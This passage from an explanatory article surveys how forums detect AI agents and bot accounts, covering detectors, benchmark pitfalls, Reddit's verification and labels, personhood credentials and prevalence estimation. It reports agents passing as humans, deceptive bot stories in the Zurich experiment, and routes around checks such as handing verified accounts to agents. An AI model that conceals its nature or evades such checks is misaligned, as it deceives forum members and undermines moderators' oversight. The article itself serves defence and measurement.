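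A lack of reciprocal comments can also suggest automation. Li found that only 1.09% of connections on Moltbook were reciprocal, meaning that each account had commented on the other's posts, compared with 20 to 30% in typical human social networks. An account that comments on hundreds of members' posts and never enters a conversation may well be a bot. But newcomers also get few replies, and a knowledgeable member of a help forum may answer many strangers without expecting comments in return. The human figure comes from social networks in general, so it doesn't show how unusual 1% would be on a forum.

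Network methods work best for whoever runs the site, because many forums don't publish who voted for what, and none should publish members' IP addresses. Outsiders usually have only a sample of accounts, which leaves out many of the connections between them. *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration* (Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues, 2026) used 30,000 accounts from TwiBot-22, a collection of a million Twitter accounts. A connection remains in the sample only if both accounts are chosen. With so few connections left, the network model did worse than a simpler program that looked at each account separately.

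Methods that compare accounts find coordinated campaigns, but they are of little use against an operator with one agent and one account. Arkady, the agent that registered on toot.wales, had no partner accounts there, so comparing accounts would not have identified it.

### Detectors that combine signals

For most of the past decade, social scientists usually detected bots with Botometer, a tool from Indiana University. A researcher entered the name of a Twitter account, and Botometer scored it by comparing its timing, contacts, profile and language with those of known bots and known people. Researchers often counted every account above some threshold as a bot.

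In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested this practice by tracking Botometer's scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied enough that an account could be classified as a bot one week and a human the next. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded that most social science studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots and many bots as people. Botometer stopped producing new scores in 2023, after Twitter ended free access to its data.

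Researchers now mostly build their own detectors and compare them on fixed collections of labelled accounts, while platforms run private systems on data that nobody else has. One of the newer research detectors is TRACE-Bot, which looks for bots that use LLMs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, gave it three kinds of input about each Twitter account:

- The profile, including the name, biography, creation date and numbers of followers.
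- The order of the account's actions.
- Scores from two free detectors of AI text for everything the account has posted.

TRACE-Bot captures the order of an account's actions by writing its history as a string of letters: O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It then compresses the string with zlib, which uses the same method as ordinary zip files. If a bot alternates between posting and retweeting, its string reads OROROR and so on, which zlib can shorten to something like "OR, repeated 50 times". A person's history usually has fewer repeated patterns, so it shrinks less. The string doesn't record the time of each action, so random delays between posts would not hide this pattern.

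Compression doesn't work for every account. A person who only replies to others produces PPPPPPPP, the most compressible kind of history, and so can look automated. A history of three posts is too short to compress, because zlib adds a few characters and makes the string longer than the original.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on two datasets. It was 98.46% accurate on Fox8-23, which has 1,140 bots found on Twitter and 1,140 people, and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, which has 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 people. The researchers also repeated the tests with one kind of input at a time.

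| Input | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Order of actions only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, where the order of actions was barely more useful than chance. An earlier compression method, which Pasricha and Hayes published in 2019, showed a similar weakness in the researchers' comparison, scoring 82% on Fox8-23 and 53% on BotSim-24. Hirwa and colleagues also found that account data such as age, follower counts and posting frequency provided nearly all of the detection performance, with only marginal gains from adding post text and profile pictures. Profile data takes little effort to collect, but it is also among the easiest things for an operator to change.

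### Why benchmark scores run high

Xiong and colleagues warn against taking bot detectors' accuracies of 98% or more at face value. Their main concern is leakage, where the accounts used to test a detector are too closely related to those used to train it. If one operator runs 100 bots that retweet one another and researchers split the accounts at random, about 80 might go into training and 20 into the test. The detector can learn this operator's habits and recognise the remaining 20, but another operator's bots would not share those habits.

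TRACE-Bot's test has this weakness because Wang and colleagues split both collections at random, and the 1,140 bots in Fox8-23 are a single botnet that Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from collections that other researchers compiled between about 2017 and 2019. A detector given each account's profile, including its opening date, could score well partly by recognising one botnet's style or by separating older accounts from newer ones. That would help explain why the profile alone was enough. A fairer test would keep all of an operator's accounts on one side of the split and include bots that appeared after training.

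The high scores also come from collections with far more bots than a forum is likely to have. TRACE-Bot's results on Fox8-23 correspond to missing three of 228 bots and wrongly flagging four of 228 people. At the same error rates, it would flag about ten bots and 17 people on a forum with 1,000 new accounts, ten of them bots. Hirwa and colleagues likewise trained and tested on equal numbers of bots and people, although people make up 86% of TwiBot-22. Xiong and colleagues say accuracy alone is a poor guide for this reason.

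Few tests use data from outside Twitter, so it is harder to establish how far accuracy falls on other platforms. Detectors can perform very differently even on two collections of similar accounts. In the TRACE-Bot comparison, the detector LMBot scored 89.7% on Fox8-23 and 48.5% on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues limit their results to English-language Twitter and name Reddit among the platforms where the method might have trouble. A forum has no retweets, for example, so the string of actions would need a different alphabet, and many forum profiles have no follower counts. To use TRACE-Bot, a forum would have to retrain it on its own accounts, which requires a reliable list of which ones are bots.

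### Reddit's search for coordinated marketing

Reddit can use far more data than academic researchers can to look for campaigns aimed at chatbots. Chatbots such as ChatGPT often cite Reddit threads when they recommend products, so companies have started planting favourable comments there for chatbots to repeat. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) covers the response Reddit announced on 6 July.

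Reddit checks signals when someone creates an account and tries to stop suspicious accounts before they post. It then uses LLMs on accounts that do post to find what it calls "coordinated patterns of fake behaviour and artificial hype" that its older systems missed. According to Social Media Today, Reddit has also begun its planned verification of accounts that look automated. The company credits the new approach with a large rise in the spam it catches, but volunteer moderators made more than half of all removals in the second half of 2025.

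Reddit's announcement doesn't explain what the LLMs receive or how they reach a decision, but they can detect coordination that a filter for copied sentences would miss. Suppose one account asks which mattress is best for back pain, and over the next two days three others recommend the same little-known brand. One mentions a physiotherapist, another an old injury and the third a hotel stay. The filter finds no copied sentences, but an LLM given all four posts can detect that the three replies make the same points in the same order, and can check whether the accounts have done this before. It could also make mistakes that the filter would not, such as flagging three satisfied customers who happen to answer the same question. Reddit has votes, addresses and sign-up times that could help distinguish real customers from coordinated accounts.

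Marketers have adapted to Reddit's enforcement. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM gets brands into chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg in a story carried by The Star that Reddit had taken down some of the company's posts. She said she kept publishing new ones at regular intervals. She also said some clients had succeeded by creating their own boards on niche topics, which made them the moderators. These clients can decide which posts stay up, so Reddit can't rely on volunteer moderators there to report the campaign.

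A system that looks for coordination will also catch people. Ten employees who praise their firm's mattress from personal accounts are coordinated, and Reddit has good reason to remove their posts, but none of them runs a bot account. The system would miss an AI agent that joins a single board and gives its own opinions about mattresses, because the agent isn't coordinating with other accounts.

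## Proving that a person is behind an account

An AI agent that works alone, writes well and posts at a human pace is hard for moderators to detect. Some forums therefore ask newcomers for evidence that a person is there, known as proof of personhood. This evidence can establish presence, meaning that somebody is at the device right now, or uniqueness, meaning that this person doesn't already have an account. A forum trying to stop one operator from running a thousand bots mostly needs proof of uniqueness.

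The table compares five methods. A passkey is a digital key stored on a person's own device, and World ID is a credential that people get by having an iris scanned.

| Method | What it checks | What the forum learns | Cost to an honest newcomer | Accounts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked a device | A person was probably there | A few seconds and a suitable device | No limit |
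| Government ID | A document, often with a selfie | Name and birth date, or only a "yes" from an outside checker | Privacy, and having a document | Limited only if the checker records which documents it has seen |
| World ID | An iris | The account belongs to a distinct person | A visit to a scanner | As many as the forum allows |
| Invitation | A member vouches | Who vouched | Knowing a member | As many as members will vouch for |
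| Fee | A payment | Sometimes payment details | The money | As many as the person will pay for |

### Passkeys

When somebody sets up a passkey, the device creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the site. To check the passkey, the site sends a random message. The owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device signs the message with the secret key. The site confirms the signature with the key it was given and never receives the fingerprint.

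Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, favours passkeys because they take little effort and don't require an ID. In its announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Reddit acknowledged that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality" and show only that a human probably did something. One person could pass the check for thirty accounts by touching the same phone thirty times. Some password managers also store passkeys, according to PPC Land. Passkeys stored this way are probably weaker evidence of a human, because an agent that controls the computer may be able to approve the request itself.

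### Government ID and iris scans

To check an ID, a site or an outside company asks for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, often with a selfie to compare with it. Reddit plans to use outside companies for these checks, and only where the law requires them, as in the UK and Australia. It called ID checks "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" option.

Photographs of documents are also becoming easier to fake. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues noted in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that AI tools can produce a realistic picture of a person holding a licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. They also cited an estimate that around 850 million people have no official ID. An outside checker that returns only "yes" protects privacy, but one passport could verify any number of accounts unless the checker also tracks which documents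 people have already used on that forum.

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris. The Block's *Reddit weighs using eyeball-scanning tech created by World crypto project* explains that the scan produces a unique mark for each person, and that new users receive a bonus in the project's cryptocurrency. The mark makes it possible to refuse a second enrolment by the same person, which neither a passkey nor an ID checker that returns only a "yes" allows.

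A newcomer has to get to a scanner and trust the company with data about a part of the body that can't be changed like a password. Some governments have restricted the project's data collection, saying that it broke local law, though Adler and colleagues noted that some later lifted their restrictions. They also warned that issuing a credential with a cryptocurrency creates a financial relationship between the company and its users, which complicates the company's incentives.

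### Invitations and fees

The Mastodon server wandering.shop has gone back to invitations, which rely on members' judgement. Requiring an invitation disadvantages people who don't know a member, including anyone who finds the forum through a search engine.

An invitation doesn't prove that the newcomer is a person, since a member can invite an agent or a second account of their own. Bots can also use their invitations to admit more bots. If each account gets three, one bot could lead to 39 more in three rounds (3 + 9 + 27). But if the forum records who invited whom, the records link all 39 to the first bot, and a moderator who finds one can use them to look for the rest.

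A fee deters a bot operator if an account costs more than it is worth to them. Adler and colleagues mention that Elon Musk gave deterring bots as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions on Twitter. They consider fees unfair to people with low incomes and too weak to stop profitable abuse. Checking that an applicant has a credit card, without charging it, doesn't help much either, because people can get virtual cards.

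Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found one black-market seller offering new Reddit accounts at 9.3 cents each and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. A $5 joining fee would raise the cost of a thousand new accounts from $93 to more than $5,000. But another seller charged $15 for a single post from an established account, so a marketer with one account could recover the fee with one advertisement.

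A fee would be a serious obstacle to agents with small budgets. A $5 charge would take at least half of a new iLands agent's starting budget. Tenner, the agent that emailed Schneier about the checks that stopped it, found a marketplace for AI agents that did not check its identity. But the only task it could have used required a stake of $13.27, and it had $4.75.

Commenters on Schneier's blog suggested much smaller charges, such as $0.00001 for any visitor who doesn't solve a CAPTCHA. At that price, a thousand sign-ups would cost one cent. The charge might cover the cost of serving pages to bots, but it would not keep any of them out.

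### The personhood-credential proposal

Adler and colleagues wanted to establish that each person is unique, as an ID or an iris scan can, without giving forums anyone's identity. Their personhood credential lets you "prove you are human without revealing anything else about your identity", co-author Tobin South said in MIT News' *3 Questions*. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link that person's activity across sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

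The proposal leaves the choice of cryptography open. One common design works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government tax office. The issuer asks for evidence from the physical world, such as a passport, and checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
2. The person's phone generates a long secret number. The issuer signs the number without seeing it, and the signed secret is the credential.
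3. When the person joins a forum, the phone puts the secret and the forum's name through a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and that nobody can practically reverse. The output is the person's pseudonym on that forum.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which is mathematical evidence that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed the secret behind this pseudonym.
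5. The forum checks the proof, and then checks whether an existing account already has the same pseudonym.

If the person tries to open a second account, the same secret and the same forum name give the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse the account. On another forum, the different name gives an unrelated pseudonym. A member of both a kink server and a chess forum would appear to be two unrelated people, and the issuer couldn't connect the accounts because it never saw the secret. The credential does not prevent other kinds of tracking, and both sites could still recognise the member's browser from its fingerprint.

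Banning also becomes more effective, because suspending a credential stops its holder from signing up again with it. Today, a banned spammer only needs another email address. However, somebody who breaks a rule by accident can't start again either.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, even though this weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts five issuers, one person could hold five accounts. A single issuer would limit each person to one account, but it could shut people out of every site that required its credential. A hostile government, for example, could refuse credentials to dissidents. Forums can also allow more than one account per credential, which would leave room for people like the Reddit users who open extra accounts to discuss something private. With five issuers and three accounts per credential, a determined person could have fifteen accounts,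 still far fewer than a bot operator would want.

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass for a person in the physical world and can't break the cryptography. It also depends on honest issuers, since an issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive is also behind World ID. However, the paper doesn't endorse any system, and it points out that a credential doesn't need biometrics. It cites British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant existing system.

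### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Reddit chose a much narrower scheme. On 25 March 2026 Huffman announced that the site would ask an account to show that a person was behind it only if its behaviour suggested automation, such as posting too fast. Reddit said these checks would be rare, but accounts that fail them may face restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Huffman promised that Reddit would not learn users' real identities, and that outside verifiers would not learn their usernames or what they do on the site.

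In March, Engadget reported that Reddit would start with Face ID and passkeys and was still considering World ID. In November, Novaknown listed World ID among the accepted methods but cited no later announcement from Reddit.

Testing only suspicious accounts spares most members any trouble, and a person whom Reddit wrongly flags can clear it up in seconds with a passkey. An iris scan or an ID check would put a much greater burden on that person. PPC Land described a Reddit user who lost her Instagram account after that site mistook her for a bot, and who couldn't get it back even after sending video recordings of herself.

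Reddit also uses user complaints as evidence, including comments that call another user a bot. Some users feared that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions to force them through verification. Huffman's post described no specific safeguards against this.

The results so far are unclear. In its prepared remarks to investors on 30 July, Reddit (2026) gave no figures for how many accounts it had asked to verify or how many had failed. CX Today (2026) reported that Reddit was blocking 23 million views of spam a day, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% between January and March. Nearly all of that period came before the verification announcement, so verification can't explain the fall.

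Reddit runs the check only on accounts it suspects. Novaknown argued that the University of Zurich's accounts would have passed because each had a researcher behind it. That is probably true of passkeys, since one researcher could have unlocked a phone for all of them. A limit of one account per person would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the researchers would have needed a different person for each of their 13 or more accounts.

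On 29 October Huffman said that Reddit would also become a "primarily logged-in experience", partly because most unauthorised scraping of its data comes from visitors who haven't logged in. McKay (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, reported that Reddit would test this outside the US first. If Reddit goes ahead, people who only read and programs that only copy pages will have more reason to open accounts. Bot sign-ups could then rise even if no more bots were trying to post.

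### Handing over a verified account

None of these methods shows who uses the account afterwards. A person can unlock a phone, scan an iris or pay the fee, and then give the password to an agent. The account would then be a bot account, even though a real person had passed the check.

Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person can hand an account to an agent. They give the example of someone who passes the check on a dating site and then has an agent run a romance scam from the verified profile. The credential reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the scam is less likely to succeed with one profile than with hundreds. They suggest that sites that forbid agents look for signs such as activity at all hours, but forums that do this would again be relying on timing methods, with their weaknesses.

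Operators could also pay people to verify accounts for them. CAPTCHA farms already pay workers to solve puzzles, and one worker can do this for thousands of accounts. If a credential allows only one account per forum, an operator who wants a thousand accounts on a forum has to recruit a thousand people. A forum that allows unlimited accounts per credential loses this protection.

Huffman seems content with a check that doesn't show who wrote a post. In an interview quoted by Biometric Update, he said he wanted to know whether a human was using Reddit "regardless of the tooling you're using". Reddit doesn't ban AI-written text, though individual boards can. The same check would be less useful to a forum such as LessWrong, where it matters who wrote the words.

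### Labels for agents that admit what they are

Some agents don't pretend to be people. Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has labelled the profiles of permitted automated accounts "Developer Platform App" if they were built with Reddit's own tools and "App" if they weren't. Developers can register their accounts, and Reddit also labels some that it identifies itself. According to Social Media Today, Huffman said that a user who sees the label knows they are "interacting with a machine, not a person".

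According to PPC Land, a moderator who runs a script to help with routine tasks could receive Reddit's label for automated accounts even if they write every comment by hand. Reddit recommends keeping separate accounts for automation and personal use, which would solve the problem for people who follow the advice.

Tenner complained to Schneier that most of the internet has nothing like this. It said that it identified itself as an AI in the first line of every post, but that "declared and undeclared draw the same 403", the code a website sends when it refuses a request. It argued that the system rewarded concealment because honesty gained an agent nothing.

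Tenner is right about the incentive, but the obstacles it lists suggest a less deliberate cause. Network-address checks and CAPTCHAs usually stop an agent before it can declare itself, so they can't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones. The Mastodon cases are stronger evidence for Tenner's complaint. The mrfr account hid what it was and got into Kingsbury's server, while Arkady admitted to being an agent and received a bill for $110.

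Forums have good reasons to refuse both labelled and unlabelled bots. Members come to talk to people, and volunteers still have to spend time reading and moderating what labelled agents post. Deception makes matters worse. Commenting on the Zurich experiment, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it "abhorrent" that a personal story invented by a bot might have influenced his opinion. A label would have removed the deception, but it would not have given him the human conversation he wanted.

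A forum could give operators a reason to declare their agents without treating the agents as members. It could ban undeclared agents and let declared ones read pages, answer questions on one board or post a few times a day. Declaring would then make sense for an operator who valued limited access more than full access with the risk of a ban. That could suit a developer whose bot answers technical questions, but it wouldn't suit a marketer whose posts work only if readers think a customer wrote them.

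### Signatures

Programs have long been able to name themselves in the requests they send to websites, but any program can use any name, so a name doesn't prove which program sent the request. Web Bot Auth, a draft technical standard, uses a signature instead. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. The website can then confirm which company's agent is visiting, regardless of the network it uses. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, so a forum could admit or refuse it without a CAPTCHA.

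A signature identifies the company but not the customer who gave the agent its instructions. It also doesn't prove that an agent is acting alone, because a person with the key can sign too. One of the emails to Schneier included an invitation to verify its sender on the agent's own website. That check could confirm that the sender controlled the site, but not that the sender was software.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a person could use a personhood credential to vouch for an AI agent without giving a name. If the agent caused harm and the person did nothing about it, the forum could suspend the credential, which would stop the person from vouching for agents there. The forum could also tell when one person was behind ten apparently separate agents.

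Proponents of having people vouch for their AI agents expect that this could work even if it were voluntary. People with nothing to hide would vouch for their agents, forums would become suspicious of agents without a voucher, and so more people would vouch. But the argument assumes that people lose little by disclosing their agents. On a forum that bans every agent it recognises, an agent with a voucher is banned at once, while one that passes for a person may stay for months.

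## How a share of new accounts is calculated

No check or detector catches every bot, so a forum can only estimate what share of its new accounts are bots. The estimate depends first on which accounts the forum counts, as the example of a forum with 250 sign-up attempts showed.

Suppose a larger forum gets 10,000 sign-up attempts in a month, 6,000 from bots and 4,000 from people. Its checks stop 90% of the bots and let every person through, which leaves 600 bots and 4,000 people. Of these, 500 bots and 1,000 people post something. Moderators then remove 400 of the bots that posted. They miss the other 100 and the 100 that never posted.

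| Accounts counted | Bots | All | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up attempts | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| New accounts | 600 | 4,600 | 13% |
| First-time posters | 500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| Accounts left standing | 200 | 4,200 | 4.8% |

Either share can also change without the other. If the forum improves its checks to stop 95% of bots, the share among new accounts falls from 13% to 7%, but the share among attempts stays at 60%. If instead each of the 5,400 blocked bots tries once more and fails, the share among attempts rises to 74%, while the share among new accounts stays at 13%.

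### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A real forum has to estimate its share of bot accounts from its detector's flags, which can be wrong. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how the correction works and when it fails.

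Let *p* be the prevalence, *q* the share of accounts that the detector flags, *s* its sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. Then:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

The first line adds up the bots that the detector catches and the people it wrongly flags. Solving it for *p* gives the second.

If a detector flags 12% of new accounts, catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of people, the prevalence of bots is (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 11.4%. This is close to the flagged share because the number of missed bots nearly offsets the number of wrongly flagged people. If the detector catches only half of the bots and the other two figures stay the same, the prevalence is 20.8%. The table keeps the 12% and the 2% fixed and changes only the sensitivity.

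| Sensitivity | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10.2% |
| 90% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 55.6% |
| 12% | 100% |

Below 12%, the formula gives a prevalence above 100%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the error rates don't fit the group. The formula also fails if the detector flags people and bots at the same rate, because the flagged share is then the same whatever the prevalence.

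Correcting a flagged share for the classifier's error rates can give impossible results, even with real data. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) classified nearly 14 million active English-language Twitter accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. According to *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, the same researchers measured a false positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 11% on labelled accounts. With those rates, a flagged share of 15% gives a prevalence of zero, and 9% gives minus 8%. Twitter certainly had some bots, so the rates can't have applied to the accounts in the count. The labelled accounts may have been harder to classify than ordinary ones, or the researchers may have used a different threshold for the count.

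Even when the error rates apply, a small test sample makes the result imprecise. In an HIV survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. Edwards and colleagues correct this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which is based on one wrong result among 32 people without HIV. A forum that tested its detector on 32 known humans would have the same problem.

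Some critics think that counting bots with a scoring tool such as Botometer is circular, because researchers who expect many bots can choose a low threshold and find many (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022, *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*). This is a fair criticism of any study that reports the raw count. The correction solves this problem only if the researcher knows the error rates at each threshold. Suppose 11.4% of accounts are bots. A strict threshold that catches 60% of bots and flags 0.5% of human accounts would flag 7.3% of all accounts, while a loose one that catches 95% and flags 8% would flag 17.9%. The formula gives 11.4% in both cases.

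### Why nobody knows the sensitivity

A forum can get a rough false positive rate by running its detector on accounts it is confident belong to people, such as members the moderators have met. These should be recent members if possible. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) warns that its method is more likely to mistake users for bots if they haven't been active on the platform for long. If the forum measured its 2% false positive rate on long-standing members, but the detector flags 8% of human newcomers, the estimate falls from 11.4% to 4.9%.

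Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because the forum needs a set of agents that resembles the ones joining, including those that nobody notices. The agents it knows about are mostly the ones it caught or that declared themselves, as Arkady did on toot.wales. If 50 agents join, the detector flags 25 of them, and moderators later find two of the others, the forum would calculate a sensitivity of 25 out of 27, or 93%, when the true figure is 50%.

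Reviewing the flagged accounts reveals little about how many bots the detector misses. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, as *s* × *p* ÷ *q*, where *s* is the share of bots the detector catches, *p* is the share of accounts that are bots, and *q* is the share of accounts flagged. In the example with 12% flagged, precision is 85% if the detector catches 90% of bots and 87% if it catches half. Moderators who checked every flagged account would find almost the same mix of bots and people in both cases, although there are nearly twice as many bots in the second.

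A detector's score on public collections of known bots is a poor guide to its accuracy on other accounts. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues trained a detector on nine of ten Twitter collections and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each collection. Its score was the average of the share of bots and the share of people it identified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%. The detector scored between 52% and 57% in six of the ten tests. The three collections on which it did clearly better shared accounts or collection methods with the others.

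In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected that Hays and colleagues had criticised the whole field after testing only detectors that learn from labelled accounts. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act together, and may work better on new bots. But Cresci and colleagues agree that a detector's score on known bots is only a proxy for how well it finds unknown ones.

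A forum could better estimate its detector's sensitivity by planting agents itself. Staff could ask colleagues to run 100 agents on various models, with instructions to join and pass as members, and count how many the detector flags. The result would hold for operators who work the way those colleagues do, but a commercial operator with more time and a better disguise would probably evade detection more often. The test is therefore likely to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate prevalence.

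### When people supply the labels

People can also look at a random sample of accounts and decide which are bots. This avoids relying on a detector, but people make mistakes too. For *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread* (2024), 315 recruits each labelled 1,000 accounts, plus 20 whose status the researchers already knew. The recruits weren't told which 20 these were. The 300 who labelled more than 80% of those 20 correctly averaged 93.75% on them.

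At one mistake in 16 accounts, human labellers can greatly overstate the share of bots when most accounts are human. If they make mistakes equally often with bots and people, they will label 8% of accounts as bots when the true share is 2%, and 15% when it is 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction works for human labellers as well as programs, so a forum can correct their total if it slips into their work some accounts it already knows to be bots or human.

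Labellers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017), four people all agreed on 81% to 96% of accounts, depending on how popular the accounts were. Their labels matched those of BotOrNot, the detector later renamed Botometer, on only 43% to 59%. Either the people or the program made many mistakes, and the people's agreement doesn't show which, because all four could share the same wrong idea of what a bot looks like. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that labellers are too ready to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions.

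Labellers also make more mistakes on harder cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of factory machinery, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to people who reviewed recordings that a program had marked as possible faults. It assumed that reviewers wrongly confirmed 5–10% of the clearer recordings, but 15–30% in a group with many borderline ones. On a test of the hardest cases, they had wrongly confirmed 58%. Most new forum accounts are hard cases because there is little to read. A forum that tests its labellers on members with hundreds of posts will underestimate their errors on newcomers.

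### Accounts that never post

In the forum with 10,000 sign-up attempts, 3,100 of the 4,600 new accounts never post, so a detector that reads posts can't classify them. If the forum counts all of them as human, it calculates a bot share of 11%, and if it counts all of them as bots, it calculates 78%. The true share, 13%, is near the lower end, but the forum can't determine that from the posts.

Outside researchers usually leave out accounts with little or no activity. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) covered only accounts with more than 200 tweets, including more than 90 in the previous three months, and the labellers in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* were told to skip inactive accounts. Varol, who led the 2017 study, notes in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) that groups of bots may only follow one another and never post,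 which makes them practically invisible to outsiders.

Deleted accounts leave a similar gap, and Varol measured its effect in a public archive of tweets. Within a year, 11.3% of the accounts had disappeared. Among those that remained, 8.6% looked like bots. When Varol counted every deleted account as a bot, the share rose to about 20%. Scoring all the accounts on their profiles at the time they tweeted gave 16.5%. The last method is the most sensible, because it includes the bots that Twitter removed without assuming that every deleted account was a bot.

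A forum's staff can classify silent accounts better than outsiders can, because they have the network address, browser details and application for every account. They can use those records to label a random sample of the silent accounts. These labels will be less reliable than labels for accounts with posts, so it makes sense to report the silent accounts separately.

### Ageing detectors and better ones

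A detector's sensitivity falls as bots change. Cresci and colleagues warn that the accounts in a public dataset are probably a few years older than the dataset's publication date, and that many new detectors rely at least partly on obsolete data. Hirwa and colleagues, for instance, trained their 2026 detector on a dataset from 2022. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which up to 29.6% of LLM-enhanced bots evaded detection.

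As a detector ages and misses more bots, the share of new accounts it flags can fall even if the true share of bots stays the same. Suppose 11.4% of new accounts are bots every year, and the detector always wrongly flags 2% of human accounts. In the first year it catches 90% of bots and flags 12% of new accounts. Two years later it catches half of the bots and flags 7.5% of new accounts, a fall of more than a third. If the forum corrected the 7.5% for detector errors but still assumed that the detector caught 90% of bots, it would estimate a bot share of 6.2%, even further from the true 11.4%.

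Conversely, when a forum installs a better detector, the flagged share can rise even if the true share of bots stays the same. If it rises from 7.5% to 12%, members read that bots have increased by 60%. Twitter's figures show how hard such a rise is to interpret. In May 2022 its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, said that the company suspended over half a million accounts a day. In an August court filing, Twitter (2022) stated that it typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day. Bot sign-ups may have grown or detection may have improved. The August figure may also cover more, since it includes accounts removed during sign-up.

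Comparing accounts of different ages can also make the share of bots appear to rise when it hasn't. *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023) scored 40 million accounts that were active on a single day, found that nearly 20% looked like bots, and reported that the proportion had increased dramatically in recent years. Since the data cover one day, the comparison is presumably between accounts opened in different years, and the site has had more time to remove the older bots. If 20% of each year's new accounts are bots and the site removes a third of the remaining bots every year, bots will make up only about 3% of the surviving accounts from five years ago. The share among the newest accounts will be much higher, even though the share of bots among new sign-ups has stayed at 20%.

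A forum that changes detectors can avoid a false rise in the share by running the old and new detectors on the same month's accounts. Any difference between the two results comes from the detectors.

### BotPercent

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a detector's total after the fact. BotPercent, the method by Tan and colleagues, adjusts the scores of several detectors before it counts anything, and its aim is to get a community's share right. It works in four steps:

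1. Merge nine public collections of labelled Twitter accounts, about 1.2 million accounts in all.
2. Train eight models on them. Two use profile data, two read each account's description and latest 20 tweets, and four use the network of who follows whom.
3. Calibrate each model, so that its scores match real frequencies.
4. Combine the models with weights learned from labelled accounts, label each account in the community as a bot or a human, and report the share of bots.

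When a calibrated model gives each of 100 accounts a 70% chance of being a bot, about 70 of them are bots. Many models are overconfident, and BotPercent corrects this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one number chosen using labelled accounts that weren't used to train the model. A temperature of 2, for example, turns a confidence of 98% into 88%. Without this step, an overconfident model can outweigh seven better ones when their results are combined.

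Tan and colleagues tested the method on ten communities in which exactly half of the accounts were bots. It overestimated the share by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 23.8 points without calibration. Without the network models, it underestimated the share by 33.8 points.

BotPercent labelled only 73.1% of individual accounts correctly, but it can still estimate the overall share of bots closely because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. For example, if a detector examines 5,000 bots and 5,000 people, misses 1,150 of the bots and wrongly flags 1,540 of the people, it will estimate the share of bots at 53.9%, close to the true 50%. With the same error rates and only 1,000 bots among 10,000 accounts, it would estimate 35%, when the true share is 10%. To check for this problem, Tan and colleagues tested BotPercent on more communities, where bots made up 10% to 90% of accounts,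 and its estimates stayed close to the true shares. The error rates must therefore have varied with the mix of accounts.

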